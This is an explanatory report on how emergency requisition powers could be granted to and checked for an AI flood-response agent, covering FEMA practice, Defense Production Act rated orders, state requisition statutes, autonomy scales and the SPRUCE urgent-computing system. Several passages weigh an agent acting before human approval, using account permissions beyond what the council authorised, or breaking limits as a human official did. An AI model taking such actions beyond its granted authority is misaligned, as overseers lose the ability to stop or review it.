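# Emergency Requisition Powers for AI Systems: How They Are Granted and Checked

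## What is emergency requisition authority, and what would an AI system do with it?

Emergency requisition authority is the power of a public body to take or use other people's property and services when an emergency leaves no time to bargain for them. The public body can do this even if the holder objects, but it usually has to pay. An AI system could in principle claim computing capacity, pumps or trucks on behalf of a city or state. Only some of these claims would be requisitions in the strict sense, and who bears the loss depends largely on whether a claim is one.

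Suppose a river city runs a flood-response agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task using tools, accounts and other software. The agent reads the river gauges and forecasts where the water will go. It has elevated access (permissions beyond an ordinary user's) to a computing cluster, a group of linked machines that all the city's departments share, and it may order pumps, fuel and trucks ahead of other buyers. At two in the morning, after heavy rain upstream, the agent forecasts that water will enter an electrical substation by seven. It buys diesel from a wholesaler and orders twelve pumps that a hire firm had promised to a builder. There are no trucks for hire, so it claims three from a removals company's yard. It also stops a traffic simulation that the planning department had been running for thirty hours, to free processors for a more detailed flood forecast.

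Assume for now that the city could lawfully give the agent all of this, which is a large assumption.

### Four powers and who loses by each

The diesel is an ordinary purchase because the wholesaler set a price and could have refused to sell. A buyer who finds the tank empty an hour later has lost only a chance to buy, since it had no right to the fuel. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) trains emergency managers to order this way. In its *Lesson Overview*, a course on managing resources during an incident, the organisation that provides the resources consents to the request.

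The city got the pumps through a priority order, which the hire firm must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders, though the city still pays. The builder, who was no party to the deal, bears the heavier loss. *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that under the federal scheme a supplier may have to divert goods that are ready for another customer. The law shields the supplier from that customer's claims for the delay, so a builder in that position could have to pay for an idle site.

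Taking the trucks is requisition in the strict sense. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Assistance Required; Compensation for Property Taken; Penalty* (2025), the governor, the state director or emergency staff whom the governor designates may commandeer vehicles, tools, medical supplies and other property when lives, property or the environment are at stake. The government must promptly pay the owner for the use of the property and for any damage to it. The same section lets those officials require people to work, and anyone able-bodied who refuses faces ten to ninety days in jail. An AI agent with all of that power could require the drivers to work as well as take their trucks, which goes far beyond ordering pumps.

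Payment also depends on whether the government confiscates the property or destroys it. *Emergency Takings* (Lee, 2015) describes an old puzzle in American constitutional law: the government must pay for property it confiscates in an emergency, yet courts have repeatedly held that it owes nothing for property it destroys to deal with one. If city crews knocked down the removals company's warehouse to let the water through, the company might get nothing for the building, though the city would still owe it for the three borrowed trucks.

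The traffic simulation was preempted. SchedMD's *Preemption*, the documentation for a job scheduler called Slurm, describes preemption as stopping low-priority jobs so that a high-priority job can run. Whoever configures Slurm chooses whether the stopped job is canceled, put back in the queue, or suspended until the urgent job ends. A suspended simulation loses a few hours, but one on the University of Pittsburgh's cluster could lose far more. According to Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions*, the manual for that cluster, a preempted job there has thirty seconds before the scheduler kills it, loses whatever it had not saved to disk, and starts again from the first line. A long job that never saves its progress may never finish. Pittsburgh's users choose that risk in return for free computing time, whereas the planners in the flood city never agreed to it and nobody will compensate them for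 the thirty hours.

The two requisitions also differ in whether a person reviews them, which matters more when the claimant is a machine. Someone at the hire firm reads the pump order and can call city hall if it looks odd. The scheduler stops the simulation without anyone reviewing the preemption, because the agent's account has the permission, whether or not the council intended this use.

### The life of a claim

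FEMA teaches six tasks for every resource at an incident: identify the requirement, order, mobilise, track, demobilise, and reimburse and restock. The sequence assumes a willing provider, so it has no step in which someone else must yield. A compulsory claim adds that step and requires a special power.

That power comes from the grant, the written or coded instrument that sets what the agent may claim, when, how much and for how long. The flood city would have two grants. One is a council resolution, which might cap the agent at twenty pumps and $200,000 a night, and the other is the permissions on the cluster. The two may not match. If the resolution allows preemption only for flood forecasts but the agent's account can stop any job at any hour, the account settings determine what the agent can actually do.

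The granted power can't be used until a trigger activates it, such as the mayor proclaiming an emergency or a river gauge rising past a set level. The gauge is quicker, but gauges break, and a gauge can bring the power into force without anyone deciding that it should.

The agent then makes the request, which FEMA asks to include the kind and quantity of goods, the time and place of delivery, and who will receive them. FEMA also allows ordering by requirement, where the requester describes the need and the supplier decides how to meet it, which suits this case well. Many local governments tell the American Red Cross the size, location and special needs of a population that has lost its homes, and the Red Cross picks the building and the staff. An agent could likewise ask for a certain number of litres a minute to be pumped out of the substation instead of asking for twelve pumps of one model.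 The hire firm knows its own stock and might find a way to do this without taking the builder's pumps.

If it can't, the claim displaces someone, who may not hear about it. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Notice of requisition* (2018), a governor or mayor requisitions property by serving notice on whoever has custody of it, and must publish a notice if that fails to reach everyone entitled to compensation. A similar rule would require notice to the removals company but would not help the builder, who owned nothing the city took.

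FEMA has arriving crews and equipment check in, but it notes that some tracking systems list them as arriving on time unless someone reports otherwise. A human logistics chief who hears that a bridge has closed will doubt that record. An AI agent that works only from the record would count the substation as covered even if the pumps were still across the river.

Requisitioned resources must then be returned. FEMA advises managers to plan the return as soon as they start to mobilise resources, and to watch for signs such as fewer new requests and more idle equipment. In Hawaii, a requisition ends automatically sixty days after the emergency proclamation, unless a separate proclamation ends it sooner. Trucks have to be driven back, but the return of computing resources can be automatic, since Slurm in its suspend mode resumes the stopped jobs when the urgent one finishes.

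In the final stage, review, the city settles the bills, hears the removals company's complaint, and asks whether the substation was ever in danger. This depends on the audit trail, a protected record of who or what acted, under which authority, on what evidence and with what result. One section of New York law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a county or city that takes private property to do so in its own name, keep a record in a prescribed form, and give the owner a copy whenever possible. The naming requirement would be useful in the AI case because it makes the city the taker, whatever software sent the claim.

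### How far the machine goes alone

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a paper on supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority, which is the set of claims it may make, from its autonomy, which is how far it may go without a person. The flood city could let its agent preempt computing jobs on its own but still require a signature for every truck. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

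Engineers have graded such arrangements since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, list each level. Four levels from the middle of the scale cover the choices that matter for requisition.

| Degree of machine authority | The pump order at 2 a.m. | If the duty officer does not answer | Level on the 1978 scale |
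|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The agent reports that twelve pumps would protect the substation | No order goes out | 2 to 4 |
| Prepares an order for signature | The agent drafts the order and sends it once the officer approves | No order goes out | 5 |
| Acts unless a person objects | The agent announces the order and sends it after, say, ten minutes | The order goes out | 6 |
| Acts and reports afterwards | The agent sends the order at once and then tells the officer | The order has already gone | 7 |

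The officer's silence means something different further down the table. Once the agent acts unless someone objects, it requisitions the same twelve pumps whether the officer considered the request and agreed, was asleep, or had a dead phone.

A signature can be a weak safeguard, though. Feng and colleagues think an agent that consults its user only for approvals suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that disengaged users will rubber-stamp its requests. At the top of their five-level autonomy scale, the user is an observer who can read the logs and hit an emergency off-switch but cannot redirect the agent. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards is close to that level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same five levels and calls for more rigorous controls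 as autonomy rises.

### The case for speed

The main reason to let the agent act before getting approval is that approval can be very slow. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, required her personal approval for every DHS expenditure over $100,000. Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee found that by 8 September the rule had delayed or left pending 1,034 contracts, grants and disaster awards, and that the average request took three weeks. When floods hit Texas that July, Noem did not authorise the deployment of search and rescue teams until more than 72 hours after the flooding began, according to Straight Arrow News' *Texas floods test FEMA’s future amid Trump reforms*, which drew on CNN's reporting.

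How much harm this did in Texas is disputed. DHS defended the rule, and the Senate figures come from the opposition party's staff. David Richardson, FEMA's acting head at the time, denied in ABC News' *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding* (2026) that the agency withheld essential support. But the queue did exist, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026) put it at about $2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money on the day the rule ended.

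An AI agent that only gave advice or drafted orders would have done little to shorten that queue, because the delay came from waiting for one person's approval. An agent with authority to act could have skipped the queue, but so could a lower-level official with authority to sign. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, chose that kind of remedy when he rescinded the rule on 1 April 2026. The episode is decent evidence against relying on a single distant approver in a flood, but weak evidence for giving the approval to software, and nobody has tested whether software would have sent the right teams.

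Richardson says that he eventually overrode headquarters and sent the support anyway, which is awkward for both sides. He judged that a limit was wrong for that night and broke it, and he could be made to explain himself. Few people would want a flood agent to break its limits in the same way. But an agent that always keeps within its limits will also keep within bad ones, so whoever writes them has to predict accurately what an emergency will require.

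The volume of orders is a second reason. FEMA acknowledges that on a major incident it may be inefficient for the commander to approve every order for food and routine supplies. The commander instead keeps approval of unusual orders, especially those that are expensive or involve outside agencies, and a written delegation of authority covers emergency spending. The same division would work reasonably well for an AI agent, which could order the diesel itself but would need approval for the trucks. Computing requests are harder to sort this way because a busy scheduler may make more decisions in a night than any officer could read.

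An agent with standing authority could also help when communications fail. FEMA asks for backup procedures in case an earthquake or hurricane knocks out the utilities that a call-out normally depends on, and such an agent could be one of those backups. But a flood that cuts the agent off from the duty officer may also cut it off from the hire firm and the gauges, and a ten-minute window for objections is useless if nobody can object. The agent is most useful when it has lost contact with its supervisors but can still reach the resource it needs, such as a cluster in the same building. In that case, though, no outsider would see the requisition.

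### Why emergency power is harder to check

Ordinary purchasing has built-in checks. A seller can refuse, and a rival who thinks the deal improper often has time to object before the goods move. In an emergency requisition, the owner cannot refuse and there is little time for anyone to object. The remaining checks tend to come afterwards and concern money. In Minnesota, an owner has thirty days to appeal the order that fixes the compensation, and the only issue on that appeal is the amount. The removals company could use that appeal to argue that three trucks for four days were worth more, but not that the city never needed them.

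It may be impossible to tell whether the city needed the pumps. If they arrive and the substation stays dry, the pumps may have saved it, or the forecast may have been wrong. Human officials face the same difficulty, but it is worse with the flood agent because the agent produced both the forecast and the order. A reviewer would therefore want gauge readings or a second forecast from another source.

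The attorney Arthur Sidney, in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, argues that agencies should decide before deployment who may pause or override an AI system, so that nobody has to work through legal, procurement and technical reviews after something goes wrong. Sidney is writing about government AI in general. In the flood city, the officer on duty at two in the morning would need the right to stop the agent, and would need to know they had it. Even then, some claims would be easier to reverse than others. Cancelling at five past two would probably get the builder's pumps back, but by six they would already be in the water. If the cluster runs on Pittsburgh's terms, the planners' simulation couldn't be recovered after thirty seconds.

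## How do governments claim materials first in an emergency?

The flood city's pump order resembles an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US statute that lets the federal government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and later administrations have used it for hurricane repairs, ventilators and infant formula. Its regulations set out who may place a compulsory order, what the order must contain and how the supplier must answer, which makes it the most detailed working model for giving an AI agent a similar power. However, the Act's process is too slow to have forced the hire firm to answer before the water reached the substation.

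### From the President to a purchasing clerk

The Act lets the President require that contracts serving the national defense take priority over any others, and make any capable supplier accept them. It defines "national defense" to include homeland security, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness, so the President can use the power in a flood. The power does not extend to employment contracts, so the President cannot use it to make truck drivers work, although a Minnesota governor can do that under state law.

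According to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), Congressional Research Service testimony to Congress, President Obama's Executive Order 13603 delegated the power to six cabinet secretaries in 2012, dividing it by type of resource. Agriculture got food, Health and Human Services got health resources, Defense got water, Energy got energy, Transportation got civil transport, and Commerce got everything else. The flood city's needs would involve three of these departments, with Commerce responsible for pumps, Energy for diesel and Transportation for haulage. Computing capacity would presumably fall to Commerce as well, because its rules define an "item" to include a service.

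These delegations change over time. In September 2026, for example, President Trump amended them so that the Interior and Energy departments can each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Software that recognised only the Energy Department's authority would have become out of date immediately.

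A priority-rated order requires authority over the goods, and it must also support a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate to the national defense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, Commerce then authorises other agencies, called delegate agencies, to put priority ratings on their orders for approved programmes. A state or local government also needs authorisation to place rated orders, so the flood city could not rate its own without it.

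FEMA used the system on a large scale after the 2017 hurricanes, issuing 515 rated orders and contracts for housing and for restoring electricity between 25 August and 30 November. That is about five a day, which a small office can read and sign. An AI agent could send five in a second, and FEMA's experience doesn't show how suppliers would cope with that rate.

Private companies pass the government's priority down the supply chain. A contractor that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, and they must do the same with theirs. A purchasing clerk at the third company in the chain, such as a bearings maker, may be using the federal government's priority without ever having dealt with a federal agency.

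### One order through the system

A rated order has four required elements, which the Department of Commerce lists in a step-by-step guide for suppliers:

1. a priority rating, made up of the symbol DO or DX and a code for the programme, so that DO-A1 is a DO order for military aircraft;
2. a delivery date, for which "as soon as possible" does not count;
3. a signature or, on an electronic order, the name of an individual authorised to sign, which raises the question of whether software could ever be the signatory;
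4. a statement that the order is rated and that the supplier must follow the regulation.

An order that lacks any of these is an ordinary order. A supplier that delays other customers for an order that turns out to be unrated has no legal protection. If an AI agent left the delivery date off an order, for example, the hire firm could face a claim from the builder.

DX orders outrank DO orders, and both outrank unrated ones. A directive from Commerce can outrank all three.

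The supplier normally has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order and fifteen for a DO order. It can't refuse an order just because it already has a full workload. If it can't meet the delivery date even after rescheduling lower-ranked work, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may also reject the order for a few commercial reasons, such as a buyer who won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. It can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

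Ten working days is too long to wait for an answer in a flood. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) widened the grounds for rated orders to include emergency preparedness and introduced shorter deadlines for those orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an order with an extra sentence invoking the emergency can require an answer in as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or twelve if it is imminent.

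In the flood city, the water has not arrived at two in the morning, so the hazard is imminent and the hire firm has until two in the afternoon to answer, seven hours after the substation floods. If the city could argue that the flooding upstream was a hazard that had already occurred, the deadline would be eight in the morning, still an hour too late. The firm might answer a phone call at once, as most people would, but the law could not require it to. An agent that drafts the order in two seconds therefore saves very little time, because the supplier may still take six hours to reply.

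The deadlines also vary with the goods. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, sets deadlines of six and twelve hours for civil transport. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) allowed two days to answer emergency energy orders, so a supplier could have left a rated order for diesel unanswered until well after the flood.

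#### A DX order meets a full order book

Suppose a factory builds ten identical pumps a week and has three weeks of work booked. An irrigation company has an unrated order for ten, due at the end of the first week. The Army has a DO order for ten due in the second week, and a mining company has an unrated order for ten due in the third. A DX order then arrives for twenty pumps by the end of the second week, and the factory accepts it the same day.

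| Week | Before the DX order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrigation company (unrated) | DX order, first ten |
| 2 | Army (DO) | DX order, last ten |
| 3 | Mining company (unrated) | Army (DO) |
| 4 | Free | Irrigation company (unrated) |
| 5 | Free | Mining company (unrated) |

The mining company's pumps were not due until after the DX order was complete, but the company waits two extra weeks because the Army's order moved into its slot. The irrigation company waits three extra weeks. Neither company can recover its losses from the factory if the factory followed the regulation.

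If the new order had been rated DO, the Army would have kept the second week, because the factory may not accept a DO order for a date that interferes with a DO order it has already taken. The new customer would have received its last ten pumps at the end of the third week. The two private customers would have waited just as long under either rating.

The factory needs motors to build the pumps, so it has to send its motor supplier a DX order with all four elements, and the motor supplier has to do the same when it orders bearings. Suppliers outside the United States don't have this duty, because the regulation has no force there. A company that runs into problems can ask Commerce to intervene through special priorities assistance, a procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) explained more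 fully.

#### Changing, limiting and enforcing an order

The eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders* lets a buyer reduce the quantity of an order without placing a new one. A change that significantly alters the supplier's schedule counts as a new order, which the supplier can again accept or reject. Suppose an AI agent reruns its flood forecast every half hour and asks for twelve pumps, then nine, then fifteen. The drop to nine would be fine, but the increase to fifteen could give the supplier a new period in which to respond. An agent that kept increasing its order might never get a binding answer, so its developers would do better to have it order once, with a margin.

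The regulation limits margins, though. A buyer may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than needed. A company that no longer needs the goods for a rated order must cancel the order or remove its rating, and tell its suppliers promptly. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the buyer's own estimate of need, which in the flood city comes from the agent.

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer. The prison term is a better deterrent, but it can only be imposed on individuals.

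### Buying first and taking outright

A rating puts the government's order ahead of other customers' orders for things a company sells, but it doesn't let the government take things the company only owns. The removals company in the flood city moves furniture and doesn't sell trucks, so it could reject a rated order for three trucks, though it would have a harder time rejecting one for haulage.

The original Act included a power to requisition property, along with powers over wages, prices and credit. Levin notes that Congress let these powers lapse after the Korean War, and the requisition title ended in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, he did not use the Act's procedure, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome and slow. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Truman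 lacked the authority for it, despite the urgency. The case is a reason to be wary of proposals to let an agent act first because the proper route takes too long.

The federal government still has some narrower requisition powers, such as the power to requisition ships in a declared emergency. The states and some foreign governments have broader ones.

| Power | Who may act | Trigger | How long it lasts | Payment |
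|---|---|---|---|---|
| US priority order | Agencies authorised by Commerce, then their contractors | An approved programme, with no declared emergency needed | Until someone fills or cancels the order | The supplier's normal price |
| Minnesota commandeering | Governor, state director or designated emergency staff | A declared emergency, when lives, property or the environment are at stake | The declared emergency | Prompt payment for use and damage |
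| Hawaii requisition | Governor or mayor | An emergency proclamation | At most sixty days from the proclamation | Compensation to everyone entitled |
| UK emergency regulations | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | An actual or imminent emergency and an urgent need for new powers | Thirty days, but only seven after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve | With or without compensation |
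| EU priority-rated request | The European Commission, once the Council has activated emergency mode | A crisis that severely disrupts the single market | Up to six months, which the Council may extend | A fair and reasonable price |

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the most sweeping of these. It lets ministers make emergency regulations that authorise officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, and the regulations can give functions to any person they name. But the Act sets tight time limits and requires the regulations to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, so a minister who refused to compensate an owner would probably have to defend that in court. British governments have been reluctant to use the Act, and even for Covid-19 they relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

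The EU's 2024 regulation on internal market emergencies, which has applied since May 2026, is much less coercive. The Commission can ask a company to prioritize certain orders, and the company may decline. If it accepts, those orders take precedence over its other obligations, and it is not liable to other customers for the resulting delays. An AI agent with this power would be far less dangerous than one that could compel companies, since a person at the company could always refuse, but it would also be less useful in a crisis when every company is refusing.

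#### What the owner gets, and what the next customer gets

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. This is usually the market value at the time of the taking rather than the owner's asking price. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), a case about a wartime requisition of black pepper, the owner had been holding the pepper for a better market and wanted 22 cents a pound. The Supreme Court awarded the government's ceiling price of 6.63 cents.

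People who lose a contract fare worse than people who lose an object. During the First World War, the Omnia company had the right to buy steel plate from a mill at less than the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output of plate for 1918. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. The builder in the flood city is in the same position, as are the irrigation and mining companies in the factory example, although there the government took nothing.

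It is reasonable to ask whether a government should have to pay for the contracts it disrupts. The argument against is that an emergency disrupts thousands of contracts, and a government that had to pay for them all would hesitate to act. But without that obligation, the body placing the order never sees much of the disruption it causes. A human buyer at least knows that builders need pumps too, and can ask the hire firm who was expecting them. An AI agent that works from prices and delivery times would ignore the delay to other customers unless someone had told it to count it.

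### An Act with days left to run

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has renewed it for only a few months at a time. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that a law passed that November extended the Act to 30 January 2026. Another extension then carried it to 30 September 2026. An AI agent with standing authority to place rated orders would have had to stop placing them for several weeks during the 2025 hurricane season.

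The September 2026 deadline also moved, to 11 December 2026, under a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House approved the stopgap bill by 370 votes to 48, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In early December, Representative Joe Courtney predicted another stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. Another stopgap would not automatically extend the Act, since Congress needed a separate clause to do that last time. If the Act lapses, the military still has a priority power under the Selective Service Act, but that power does not help with floods.

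H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to September 2031 and change when the government may use it. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 on 15 April 2026. By 13 August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The September stopgap did not change the substance of the DPA.

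Currently, the President only has to deem a priority contract "necessary or appropriate" to the national defense. The bill would delete "or appropriate". It would also limit the powers to addressing a national emergency declared by the President, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster law), or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the President's use of priorities and allocations generally.

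The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) might restrict less than that. It adds the new condition to section 101(b), which in the current Act limits only the government's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. On that reading, an agency could keep placing ordinary rated orders with no emergency declared, and the new condition would apply only to market-wide controls. Those controls would also expire after one year, unless the President extended them by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress personally rather than through a delegate. The bill would raise the $10,000 fine to $100,000.

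A declared emergency would be a much better trigger for an AI system than the present one, which depends on whether a President deems something necessary. Software can't sensibly check that, but it can check whether a declaration exists. Requiring a declaration does little to limit the powers by itself, though, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time. The one over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 has been renewed every year since. The bill's useful requirement is that the powers address the emergency in question, and someone would still have to judge whether a given pump order did.

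### Claims on AI and computing

The clearest attempt to use the Act against an AI company came in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was refusing to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until that Friday to give the military unrestricted access. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) gave the same account, citing people familiar with the meeting.

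No order under the Act is known to have followed. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). So no court has ruled on whether Hegseth could have used the Act to do what he wanted.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government was demanding, and that the statute is ambiguous in ways that help both sides. Under the rules for rated orders, if the Pentagon had wanted Claude as Anthropic sells it, only sooner than other customers, that would have been a normal priority order. If it wanted a version retrained without safeguards, Anthropic could have rejected the order on the permitted ground that it supplies no such product.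 The government's best reply is that the Act reaches anyone the President finds capable of performing a contract, and a company that can train a model can presumably retrain it. The hardest case is a demand for the same model without the usage restrictions. A supplier may reject a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, but it is unclear whether a ban on autonomous weapons counts as one of those terms.

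The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies in this way would shatter its bipartisan support, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported. The unanimous committee vote on H.R. 7688 seven weeks later suggests the support survived, though perhaps only because nobody carried out the threat.

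The other prominent uses in 2026 had little to do with computing. In June, Trump invoked the Act to bring munitions makers into voluntary agreements. *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (CBS News) linked this to the war with Iran. In August, Commerce used the allocation power, which controls where goods go rather than putting one order ahead of others. It told sellers of tungsten scrap and of "black mass", a recovered material containing critical minerals, to sell all of it to US persons each month, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The order expires after a year and companies can ask for exceptions, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm.

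Allocation orders may matter more for computing than priority orders. One kind, called a set-aside, requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. Commerce could in principle use one to make a cloud company hold back some of its processors through the flood season. The eCFR requires such orders to state exact start and end dates, so the company would know how long to keep the processors available. The slow process of notices and objections would then take place weeks before the flood, and the agent would only have to claim processors already reserved.

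## How do computing systems put emergency work first?

Processors reserved for a flood would sit idle for most of the season, so the people who run supercomputers prefer to fill a machine with ordinary work and clear some of it away when an emergency arrives. In 2006, a group at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago introduced SPRUCE, a system for doing this on US research supercomputers. By the next spring, software was using it to claim priority automatically when storms threatened. SPRUCE is a close precedent for the flood city's agent, but only for the computing part of the agent's job.

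### Waiting for a supercomputer

A supercomputer is usually a cluster of hundreds or thousands of machines called nodes. A user writes a short script that specifies the program to run, the number of nodes it needs and the longest time it could take. The script joins a queue with everyone else's, and the scheduler starts the job when enough nodes are free, so the user doesn't need to be present.

Jobs on high-performance computing (HPC) systems can wait in a queue for minutes or weeks, according to a survey by Reuther, Arndt and colleagues (2026), *Interactive and Urgent HPC*. They attribute the queue to the cost of the machines. Operators justify that cost to their funders by keeping the machines busy, commonly more than 95% of the time, and a long queue means there is always another job to start.

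The scheduler can run jobs out of order. Suppose a cluster has 100 nodes, 60 of them are busy until noon, and the next job in line needs all 100. If someone submits a two-hour job for 40 nodes at nine o'clock, the scheduler can run it on the idle nodes without delaying anyone. This is called backfilling.

Giving a job a higher priority moves it up the queue but doesn't free any nodes. If the running jobs have three days left, even a top-priority job could wait three days. Preemption avoids this wait by stopping running jobs to free their nodes. In a pump factory, this would be like pulling half-built pumps off the line to make room for an urgent order, instead of only moving the order up the production schedule.

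The simplest way to get priority is to ask a person. Under Idaho National Laboratory's *Prioritization Policy*, users send a support ticket with a justification, and the director of scientific computing can raise their priority for a short, fixed period. That would suit a project with an important deadline, but in an emergency at night it works only if someone is awake to read the ticket. Users can also reserve nodes in advance, which works for a planned experiment but is little help with an unpredicted flood.

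### A token for going first

SPRUCE, short for Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment, is based on a method used in the telephone system. Officials at US hospitals, fire departments and emergency call centres carry a card with an authorisation number, which they use to move their calls to the front of the queue when a disaster jams the network.

SPRUCE replaced the card number with a "right-of-way token", a string of 16 characters. Its designers considered digital certificates and other secure methods, but they wanted a code that one person could easily pass to another. Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues argue in *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing* that complicated security could itself slow an emergency response.

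An administrator creates the token before any emergency and sets six attributes. If the flood city's cluster used SPRUCE, a token for its agent might look like this:

| Attribute | Possible setting for the flood city |
|---|---|
| Machines it covers | The city's shared cluster |
| Highest urgency it allows | Orange, the middle of three levels |
| Session lifetime | Six hours from activation |
| Expiry date | The last day of the flood season |
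| Project name | River flood forecasting |
| People to notify | The duty officer and the cluster's administrator |

Someone can activate the token at any time until its expiry date at the end of the season. The agent then has six hours, the token's lifetime, to submit urgent work. In *SPRUCE*, an earlier paper on the system, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues expected most lifetimes to be between 4 and 24 hours.

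An urgent session then goes through these steps:

1. Something triggers it, such as a phone call to the project's leader or an automatic message from a tsunami buoy.
2. A "first responder", one of the senior staff whom the project's leader has chosen, enters the code on a web page. Software can also send the code directly, with no person involved. The session starts immediately and the system alerts the people on the notification list.
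3. The token holder adds the users who may submit urgent jobs, or removes them. The holder can also prepare this list in advance.
4. A user submits a job and marks it yellow (important), orange (high) or red (critical). Jobs without a colour get no special treatment, even during a session.
5. The cluster asks the central SPRUCE server whether this user has an active token that covers this machine at this level of urgency. The designers call this the "Mother, may I" request.
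6. The server grants or refuses permission and logs the request either way.

The session ends when its lifetime runs out, and administrators can revoke a token at any time. Ending a session stops new urgent jobs, but those already running continue. A six-hour session could occupy a machine for days if the agent submitted a long job in the last few minutes.

SPRUCE also depended on one central server. If that server failed or users couldn't reach it, nobody could submit an urgent job, so its designers planned backup servers. The transferable code was another weak point, since someone who copied it might be able to start a session. Newer credentials can tie a permission to one particular AI agent.

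#### Permission to enter and permission to go first

Users need an ordinary account on the machine and have to log in as usual, even if they have a token. The token only lets them ask for priority once they are logged in. Without an active token, they wait in the queue.

This separation would bring the permissions on the agent's account closer to what the flood city's council authorised. With SPRUCE, the agent could use its account for routine forecasts all year and have no special priority until a session began. Even during a flood, its jobs would stay in the normal queue unless it marked them urgent.

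The server checks who is asking, for which machine, at what urgency and when, but not what the job is for. Beckman and colleagues write that a scientist with a token for flood forecasting shouldn't use it to meet a paper deadline, but the permission check wouldn't prevent this. They expected people to use their judgment, as callers do before dialling 911, and relied on reviewing the logs afterwards. An AI agent would need explicit rules about which jobs count as flood forecasts, or a second program to check them.

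The designers also noticed that giving someone a token transfers the choice to preempt jobs from the administrator to that person. The administrator is also making a promise without knowing what future conditions will be. Beckman and colleagues thought the loss of hands-on control would be a challenge for administrators.

### Making room on a full machine

SPRUCE only determined whether a job could claim urgent status. Each computing centre chose how to handle urgent jobs, because the centres were independent and their machines differed. Beckman and colleagues describe four possible responses.

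| Response | What happens to running jobs | When the urgent job starts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run next | They finish normally | When enough nodes come free, possibly after hours or days | The result may come too late |
| Suspend | They stay frozen in memory and resume later | Almost immediately | Frozen jobs may lose network connections, and a crash destroys both jobs |
| Save and restart | The system saves them to disk and restarts them later, possibly on another machine | After the save, which can take 30 minutes or more on large systems | Some systems can't do it reliably |
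| Kill | They lose any work that their users haven't saved | Often within several minutes | Other users lose their work |

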